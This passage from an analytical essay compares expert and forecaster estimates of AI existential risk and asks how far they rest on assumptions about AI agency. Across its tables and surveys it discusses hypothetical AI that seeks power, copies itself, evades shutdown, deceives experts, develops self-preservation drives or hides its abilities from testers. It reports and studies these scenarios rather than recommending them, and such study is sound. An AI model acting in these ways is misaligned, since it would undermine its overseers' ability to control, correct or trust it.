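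The two economists knew of no experts who had given estimates for the four probabilities, so they made up sets of numbers that roughly reproduce various public estimates of the overall risk. They warn readers not to attribute these numbers to the people who gave the public estimates. The last column of the table is derived from their equation.

| Scenario | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Total | Total if takeover were certain |
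|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% | 95% |
| Chances Are Slim | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| 20% for Alignment or Control | 95% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 73% | 91% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% | 53% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 65% |
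| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | 3.8% |
| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Growiec and Prettner state that transformative AI will be "highly agentic" and don't assign that claim its own probability. A reader who disagrees would probably lower p2, but p2 covers more than agency. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover partly because a power-seeking system will attempt one, and partly because companies will voluntarily hand over decisions, since firms that wait for slow human managers will lose to firms that don't. This handover could happen even if no AI system sought power.

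The last column therefore shows the most that doubt about agency could be lowering each total through p2. The totals in "Machines of Loving Grace" and "Grok Will Know Better" are 20% and 15%, but certainty about takeover would more than triple one and raise the other by only a quarter. Two people could publish nearly the same overall risk even if one relied heavily on the hope that AI won't take over and the other on the hope that an AI that takes over will be friendly.

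The equation also sets the risk to zero if there is no takeover, though Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to their figures.

### What happens when each number becomes a range

All these calculations use a single number for each step, although few forecasters would defend theirs to the nearest ten percentage points. The interactive model based on Carlsmith's premises lets users replace each number with a range whose width depends on how much his reviewers disagreed. Many times over, it then draws a random value for each premise and multiplies the values together.

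Starting from Carlsmith's 5%, the median result drops to about 0.75% as the ranges get wider. That might look like good news, but the mean hardly changes. A product is small if any one of its factors is small, so most of the draws give low totals. A few draws have high values for every premise, and these keep the mean up. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, the rule is

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + Cov(x, y)

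where E is the mean and Cov is again the covariance. If x and y vary independently, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product depends only on their separate means. (The mean falls very slightly in the model because it keeps each premise's median fixed instead of its mean.)

*A model based approach to AI existential risk* also considers a version of the argument in which humanity survives only by solving six problems. Wider ranges would then lower the median chance of survival and make catastrophe look more likely, whereas in the other version the same uncertainty makes it look less likely. Both impressions are wrong, because the probability of a single event depends on the mean. Somebody who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 0.1% should put the overall risk at about 25%.

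Bates reaches a very different conclusion from the same kind of calculation, with a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and a better than even chance that the risk is below 3%. Yet multiplying the average answers from Bates's own survey gives 18.7%. Much of the difference comes from how one summarises a wide range of results.

Commenters on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, argued about whether to use the geometric mean of the odds or the ordinary mean of the probabilities. For a risk that is either 50% or 0.1%, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3% instead of 25%. One commenter considered the geometric mean a good default, with some exceptions, for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people. But when one person is unsure which of two worlds we live in, the law of total probability requires the ordinary mean, so the 1.6% is a poor guide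 to the overall risk.

Bates makes a better case about what to research. If most of the risk is concentrated in a minority of possible worlds, finding out whether ours is one of them would be very valuable. Bates recommends prioritizing research on whether alignment will be easy over questions like when AGI will arrive.

Using ranges doesn't by itself change the weight of the incentives premise. If the premises vary independently and this one has a mean of 80%, raising it to 100% still multiplies the mean total by 1.25, however wide the other ranges are. The interactive model treats the premises as independent, but they may not be. For the forecaster who thinks that strong incentives and disempowerment both depend on how useful planning is, drawing the two numbers together instead of independently would raise Carlsmith's mean total from 5.1% to 5.5%.

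## What do forecasting tournaments and expert panels assume about agency?

Forecasting tournaments and expert panels mostly collect direct estimates, which combine every route to catastrophe. Exceptions include Good Judgment's premise-by-premise forecasts and those of the forecasting group Samotsvety, which also used Carlsmith's idea of an APS system. Elsewhere, the best evidence of what forecasters assume about agents is the exact wording of the questions and the forecasters' written reasons.

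### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Not all the experts worked on AI, since the tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

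Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the medians for AI:

| By 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe due to AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction due to AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The catastrophe figures use the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and they don't separate deaths caused by agents from deaths caused by people using tools. Both groups thought a catastrophe would most likely stop short of extinction. Misuse could therefore account for much of the 12% and the 2.13%, but these figures don't show how much.

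Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 of the 172 questions and finds that both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, and the experts had given 24.6%. The largest error was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

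These misses are weak evidence about whether the forecasters were also wrong about AI pursuing goals. The other three tests cover mathematics problems, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and a system that only answers questions could pass all four. The forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, which bears on the capability part of Carlsmith's first premise.

The scores also don't show whose estimate of extinction to believe. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

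### What the follow-up project counted as an AI catastrophe

The institute's next project shows much more of the forecasters' reasoning. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. It chose the sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, from the tournament's participants because they had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Over eight weeks, the two groups read each other's arguments, debated on a forum and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

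Neither group changed its mind much. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

The rules for what counted as caused by AI were broad. More than 80% of a panel of researchers would have to believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022, so misuse counts. In their notes on a related question about smaller disasters, the organisers said that a terrorist who used AI to build a much more dangerous bioweapon would qualify, but that AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not, because similar violence could have happened without them.

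One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call by the alias Blake, thought AI would be so widespread by 2100 that it would be involved in almost any disaster big enough to kill 60% of humanity, except an asteroid strike. On that reading, a forecast of AI catastrophe is close to a forecast of catastrophe in general, and much of the risk it covers has nothing to do with agents.

The rules defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% partly because they had come to take such outcomes more seriously, giving them a 10% chance. The headline figures therefore include catastrophes caused by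 people misusing a tool but leave out some takeovers, which are among the outcomes that depend most on agency.

### Which route to extinction each side feared

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked separately about different routes to extinction. These questions are the most useful part of the project for judging how much agency matters.

| Extinction by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio |
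|---|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 18 |
| Powerful AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 800 |
| It happens without anyone or any AI intending it | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |

The groups disagree about every route to extinction, but by far the most about AI that causes it intentionally, which would be an agent on almost any definition. This route accounts for about 77% of the sum of the concerned group's three medians and about 28% of the sceptics' sum. The sceptics' largest item is misuse, at about 53%. The sceptics' shares are calculated from the less rounded figures that the ratios imply. All these percentages are rough, because the groups were small and medians of separate questions needn't add up to a meaningful total.

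They also don't divide the risk neatly into agents and tools. One example of unintended extinction was a failure of critical infrastructure, which needs no agent. Another was profit-maximising AI systems that release enough carbon dioxide to make most of the Earth uninhabitable. Those systems would be pursuing a goal, though not extinction. If all the unintended cases were like the second example, agents would account for about 97% of the concerned group's sum and 47% of the sceptics'. People might also misuse an agent rather than a tool, which would raise both figures.

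### Did the sceptics expect tools?

Some sceptics questioned whether AI would become an agent. Rosenberg and colleagues analysed what the sceptics expected instead of catastrophe. One possibility was that AI would stay more like a tool than an agent and affect the world much as the internet has. A sceptic under the alias Eve wrote that language models are models of language, "not digital hyperhumanoid Machiavellis working to their own end". Another, Gus, doubted that scaling up existing systems would produce what he called sentience, or "independent agency".

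But the sceptics also expected futures with agents in them. In one, AI is agent-like and things go well because people or other AI systems control it, or because it shares human values. Nobody published a probability for the tool future alone, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the sceptics' optimism depends on it.

The sceptics' doubts about agency would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. Suppose a sceptic thought a world with agents carried a 20% risk, the same as the concerned group's overall figure, and a world without them carried none. To reach 0.12%, the sceptic would have to believe there was only a 0.6% chance of agents appearing by 2100. If the concerned group put the risk with agents above 20%, and the sceptic agreed, that chance would have to be even lower.

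That would be hard to reconcile with the sceptics' other answers. Their median probability of "powerful AI" by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Powerful AI was defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The definition doesn't include planning or strategic awareness, so a sceptic could have been picturing a tool, but it would be strange to be almost certain that a system that outperformed people at nearly every job never planned anything.

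The two groups disagreed more about deployment. The median sceptic saw a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of cost, coordinated decisions or something else. The median among the concerned group was 4%. Together with the 10% chance that powerful AI never arrives, the sceptics' figure implies roughly a 70% chance of wide deployment. If all the risk they saw depended on wide deployment, treating it as certain would raise their risk estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.17%.

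Most of the gap must therefore come from what the two groups expected deployed systems to do and how they expected people to respond. The sceptics saw dangerous goals as a small part of a very large set of possible goals. They thought that deception and violence have drawbacks for a system that uses them, that AI trained on human data would probably pick up human values, and that killing everyone is extremely difficult. They considered instrumental convergence possible but undemonstrated. A concerned participant, Stella, replied that even a system with limited goals can have reasons to seek resources and avoid interference. She also expected that somebody would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that systems made safe by strict limits might be unable to stop that system.

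Gus took agents seriously and still gave a low overall forecast of 0.5%. He put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that other sceptics would find this high. If extinction could come only from an AI that sought it, his forecast implies a combined probability of about 3% for everything else required, including that a sentient AI appears by 2100 and that it could succeed.

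The two groups also disagreed about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. For a broad set of bad outcomes from AI, the sceptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group gave 35%, 3% and 1% for the same periods. As with Wallace's low figure for Carlsmith's first premise, the sceptics' low figure for this century partly reflects an expectation that the danger will come after the deadline, rather than confidence in safety.

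One sceptic had also worked through Carlsmith's premises and got a probability about a hundredth of their direct forecast. They said they had been "hedging up" the direct forecast, partly because they disliked giving 0%. The gap between the two methods is much bigger here than in the group averages from Bates's survey, but forecasters have little basis for either estimate when the probabilities are this small.

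### Would evidence of autonomous AI change their minds?

Participants also forecast whether certain events would happen by 2030 and how each would change their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. The table includes the events each group would find most informative, along with others about AI acting on its own. The first five rows concern autonomous or power-seeking AI.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
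|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI sways a democratic election without human direction | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.10% |
| A leading model shows it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | 15% | 18% / 21.3% | 5% | 0.22% / 0.10% |
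| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked | 10% | 30% / 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters put AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
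| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Experts accept a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| An international AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% | 17% / 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% / 0.12% |

Each figure is a separate median, often from a different person, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these questions, though they spent about an hour on the self-copying question.

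All five events involving autonomous AI would raise the sceptics' median estimate, in two cases about tenfold. Capability alone would have much less effect. If AI could reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, the median would stay at 0.12%. This suggests that the sceptics thought autonomy was important but wanted to see it cause problems before they worried. But none of these events would take the median above 1%, not even the discovery that AI could copy itself and resist shutdown.

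Some individuals would change their estimates more. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5% if evaluators found those abilities, because he thought it would mean people were building systems on the way to being "autonomous, independently agentic". He gave that finding a 3.5% chance, so about a third of his 0.5% came from cases where it happened. Kim, another sceptic, would go from 0.02% to 5%. But an appendix to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives a much smaller median change for the group, from 0.1% to 0.25%.

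The concerned group was divided over what such a finding would mean. Five members would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points. Ume would lower a 60% estimate to 3%, reasoning that a misaligned system clever enough to have these abilities would be unlikely to show them to its testers, so an AI that did show them would probably be aligned. Others thought that a finding by 2030 would mean the tests worked and might lead to a policy response.

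This makes it unusually hard to infer forecasters' assumptions about agency from their forecasts. The same evidence could raise the probability that agents exist and lower the probability that they are dangerous. Demonstrations of AI seeking resources or self-preservation could also reduce deployment. When asked about published examples, Gus said they would just mean that "AI will not be trusted to be agentic".

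The question about copying and shutdown was still the best one the project found for reducing disagreement between the two sides. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, it would narrow the gap more than any other question due to be settled by 2030. But the reduction was small: Blake and Yael, a typical pair, were 22.7 percentage points apart and would expect to be 21.5 points apart once they knew the answer. Most of that reduction would come from Yael's estimate falling if evaluators did not find these abilities. If evaluators did find them, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, leaving the two further apart than before.

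The sceptics found it most informative to ask whether other superforecasters would change their minds, while the concerned group found it most informative to ask whether alignment researchers would. Presumably each group thought that if people it trusted changed their minds, they would have seen good evidence. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about the significance of this distrust between the groups. One suggested that the concerned side has to rely on long theoretical arguments because it is predicting a break with history. Another answered that such arguments are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign that this one is too. That is a fair reason to be cautious about instrumental convergence in particular, since the sceptics' complaint was that nobody had shown it happening. It has less force against the claim that people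 will build agents, which rests on a much shorter argument.

### An assistant or a rival to the best humans

The institute's newer panel comes closer to comparing worlds with different kinds of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts. In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely an AI-related catastrophe would be under different rates of progress up to 2030, using the same threshold for a catastrophe as in the tournament.

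The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the slow scenario as a world in which AI is "merely a capable assistant to human workers". In the rapid scenario, AI can "match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks". The median expert's forecasts were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
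| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

This is the closest the published forecasts come to comparing assistant-like AI with more autonomous AI. The scenarios also differ in other ways, so the estimates of 2% for the assistant-like scenario and 10% for the more autonomous one don't isolate the effect of agency on risk.

The scenarios differ mainly in how capable AI is. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel in 2025, describes AI in the rapid scenario as compressing years of research into days or weeks and independently developing cures for cancer. A system that good at biology could help someone make a biological weapon even if it acted only when asked. Some of the eight-point difference therefore reflects how capable the AI is rather than whether it is an agent. The rapid scenario also gives governments less time to prepare, which is the reason both optimistic and pessimistic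 forecasters gave for expecting more danger.

The scenarios also describe AI in 2030, while the forecasts run to 2100. In the slow scenario, people could still build powerful agents in 2045, and the 2% includes any risk from those agents. That may be part of why the ratio falls from 12.5 to 5 after 2030. The comparison for 2030 avoids this problem, but the probabilities are so small that it's hard to rely on them much.

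The 2% is too high as an estimate of the risk without agents if much of the 2% comes from agents that arrive late. But it is too low as an estimate of the risk in a world of extremely capable tools, because the tools in the slow scenario are so limited. An assistant can also be an agent, since it may plan how to carry out its employer's requests.

A rough calculation shows how much the scenario affects the overall risk estimate. In 2025, the average expert on the panel gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk by 2100 in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%, and being certain of rapid progress would multiply that by 1.3 to 2.6. The scenario percentages are panellists' predictions of what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality,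 so they aren't quite ordinary probabilities. The calculation also mixes averages with medians from a later survey, and it estimates the effect of rapid progress, of which agency is only a part.

Forecasters also disagreed about what makes a catastrophe AI-related. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress was rapid, and roughly 30% if it was slow. Some who gave AI a large share argued, much as Blake had, that it would be involved in almost every path to disaster. On this view, both a takeover by agents and a pandemic that began with a person asking an AI tool for help would be AI catastrophes.

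### Smaller disasters

The same wave of the panel covered AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. For this question, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the causes forecasters mentioned most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

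None of these routes requires misaligned power-seeking. An AI system can cause a blackout through a simple mistake, like the faulty grid controller in Carlsmith's example, and an "autonomous" weapon may choose its own targets without understanding anything about power. Some of the cyberattacks could involve AI agents, but they could also involve criminals with good software. Experts can therefore be fairly confident that a serious AI disaster will happen without having a firm view on agency. The same routes may not account for most of the 10% forecast, since an accident that kills 50 people and a disaster that kills 800 million may have very different causes.

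Asking about types of risk doesn't always separate the routes to catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who rated how severe different AI risks could become. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, the category with the highest probability of catastrophic outcomes, at 21.5%, was "dangerous capabilities", which includes deception, weapons development, hacking and the ability of AI systems to spread themselves. The harm may come from malicious people, AI systems pursuing misaligned goals or unintended failures, so two experts could give this category the same figure even if one was thinking of a terrorist and the other of a runaway agent.

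## What do surveys of AI researchers show about agency and risk?

Forecasting panels have rarely asked whether advanced AI systems will have goals. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put that question to 111 people who work on machine learning or have studied it at graduate level. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied.

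Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on the most common objections in Vael Gates's 42 interviews with AI experts. One objection was that AI systems will only be tools, so this is at least a common reason for doubting the risk. The table begins with the statements on which safety researchers and academics differed most.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
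|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
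| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The overall mean for the statement about tools was 3.06, almost exactly neutral.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who expected AI systems to be tools also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves. They wanted AGI sooner and knew less of the safety literature. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expect AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

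Doubts about agency are correlated with doubts about risk, but fairly weakly. Field's diagram of the clusters includes any correlation of at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation also doesn't show which belief comes first. Some people may dismiss the risk because they expect AI to be a tool, while others may call AI a tool because they already think the fears are exaggerated.

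Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21% of respondents, about two dozen people, knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Of those, 29% expected AI systems to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. In a group that small, the difference is about three people. It could also arise because worried people read more about AI risk.

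Field's survey included an experiment in which each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Field found no statistically significant differences between the passages' effects. This result does not support the idea that knowledge changes minds, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of it.

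The two clusters fit the differences between professions less well than they fit the correlations. Industry researchers were the most inclined to expect tools and safety researchers the least. But safety researchers scored only about half a point below academics on the statement about tools, compared with 1.7 points below on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. They were also barely more likely to expect self-preservation drives. They differed mainly on how serious the risk is and whether an off switch would work. Carlsmith's reviewers likewise disagreed mostly about premises other than the incentives to build agents.

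These comparisons depend on very few people. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so the group almost certainly had only seven members, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme. If one of them switched their answer from one end of the scale to the other, the group's average would change by 0.57, which is more than the gap between safety researchers and academics on the statement about tools.

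The 37% is a share of respondents, so it also shouldn't be used as the probability that the agency premise is false. Respondents who are 55% sure and 95% sure may both tick "agree". If everyone who agreed gave the statement a probability between 50% and 95%, and everyone else gave it between 5% and 50%, the average probability could be anywhere from about 22% to 67%.

The statement also differs from Carlsmith's premise. A system can plan agentically without having goals of its own. If it spends five years making a company grow because its owner told it to, it is an agentic planner, but a respondent could reasonably call it a tool. The statement also refers to future AIs in general, while Carlsmith's premise requires only some of them to be agents. One respondent did object to agency directly, writing that language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives".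 Another thought the real danger was unethical corporations, which might be just as dangerous with AI tools as with AI agents.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

AI Impacts has surveyed far more researchers and asked them for probabilities. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues took part (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). This is the newest wave with published results. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods that results from a 2024 wave were coming soon.

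The survey had three versions of its question about extinction. The first was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first. The figures below come from the paper's 2024 preprint and its published version.

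| Cause named in the question | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) | Answers in 2023 | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | 5% (14.4%) | 655 | 41% |

In both years, the answer to the question about control was higher than the answer to the broad question. It should be no higher, because losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity.

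Each person saw only one version of the question, so the gap doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so an unusually worried sample would raise the answers to both and couldn't by itself explain the gap. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 standard errors, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In 2022, when only 149 and 162 people answered the two versions, the gap was 4.8 points, or about 1.8 standard errors, which is inconclusive alone but in the same direction.

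That leaves the wording of the questions as an explanation. A question that names a way for things to go wrong may bring a disaster to mind more easily than one about "advances". Some respondents may also have taken the loss of control for granted and estimated only how likely it would be to end in extinction, which should give a higher number. AI Impacts' results can't distinguish these explanations.

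The medians make the effect look bigger than it is. Many people answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%. The share who answered at least 10% was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the one about control. Because that small increase crossed 50%, the median doubled, while the mean rose by only a fifth.

The two answers can't show how much of the risk researchers attribute to loss of control. Dividing the mean for loss of control by the mean for the overall risk gives 120%, which is impossible for a share. The gap suggests that wording affects the answers by at least as much as any difference between the two risks, so the risk from other causes could still be substantial. To get a meaningful share, a survey would need to put both questions to the same people and make clear that one risk is part of the other.

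Other answers in the same survey suggest that researchers don't regard misuse as negligible. When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI helping dangerous groups make things like engineered viruses, and the same share did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because people set its goals wrongly ranked seventh. These ratings combine how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, so they can't be converted into shares of extinction risk.

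An "inability to control" AI also doesn't imply that the AI is an agent. People can lose control of a badly designed financial system or a spreading computer virus, though neither plans anything. The question is closer to Carlsmith's subject than the broad one is, but someone could answer it with a high probability without expecting APS systems to exist.

In another of the survey's questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, about seven points below the 16.2% for the broad question, although assuming such powerful machines should, if anything, raise the risk. This wording effect is more than twice that of mentioning control. Having to consider all five outcomes may have made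 people more aware of the good ones.

### Researchers expected goals more than power-seeking

In the part of the AI Impacts survey most relevant to agency, respondents judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. More than 80% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

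This resembles the sceptical forecasters' view, which accepted capable AI but doubted that it would seek power. Expecting AI to find unexpected ways to achieve goals is only weak evidence that researchers expected agentic planning, because a game-playing program can do this too. The answer about power is more informative. The question was about "at least some" leading systems, so one would have been enough, but most respondents still didn't think power-seeking was likely. They may have doubted instrumental convergence, expected developers to prevent power-seeking, or thought 2043 too soon.

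In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, cited by Grace and colleagues, Michael and colleagues came closer to asking about AI acting by itself. Of the respondents, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That wording excludes a terrorist who only gets advice from AI, but it includes errors by systems that don't plan, such as an early-warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles.

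### How much depends on who answers

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Its best evidence is that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Campaigners are unlikely to be in that group, so they probably aren't responsible for the headline figure.

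Respondents may also say 5% when they mean something tiny. In an earlier study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its results, since someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. The researchers who had thought most about the subject also gave somewhat higher answers.

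Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another team's survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, which suggested that they were less worried. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the people contacted responded. The two surveys' results are also compatible, since a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of human extinction and still worry more about misinformation.

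Answers can change greatly when the respondents and the wording both change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event about AI risk, using an adapted version of the broad AI Impacts question. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, around ten times the AI researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, and they picked from ranges instead of typing a number. The question also included the word "unimpeded", and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered. Because all of these things differed at once, nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

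The 2023 results may also be out of date. In that survey, about 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differed, so the two figures don't measure a trend, but they are a reason not to treat the 2023 answers about power-seeking as researchers' current views.

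### People who work on AI risk

Surveys of people who specialise in AI risk produce much higher numbers. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contacted about 117 people at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons:

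- Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research: median 20%, mean about 30%.
- AI systems don't do or optimise what the people deploying them intended: median 30%, mean about 40%.

The second question excludes most misuse, because an AI system that gives a terrorist the pathogen he asked for has done what he wanted. But the question doesn't mention planning, goals or power. A faulty grid controller also fails to do what its operators intended, as would any non-agentic system whose mistakes did lasting damage to the future. The 30% therefore combines misaligned power-seeking with failures that need no agent. For someone who reads the question this way, the 30% is an upper limit on the risk from misaligned power-seeking, but it doesn't show how far below that limit the risk is.

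The respondents' comments show how differently they read the questions. One answered 50% to the second question, but noted that this included futures in which nobody ever develops AI good enough to produce a near-ideal world, and gave about 15% on a narrower reading. Another took the question to be about AI systems that harm the future and answered 56%, but said they would answer 38% to the literal wording, since a bad person's AI might do more good by disobeying. A third was unsure whether "drastically less" valuable meant a ruined world or a wonderful one that could have been even better.

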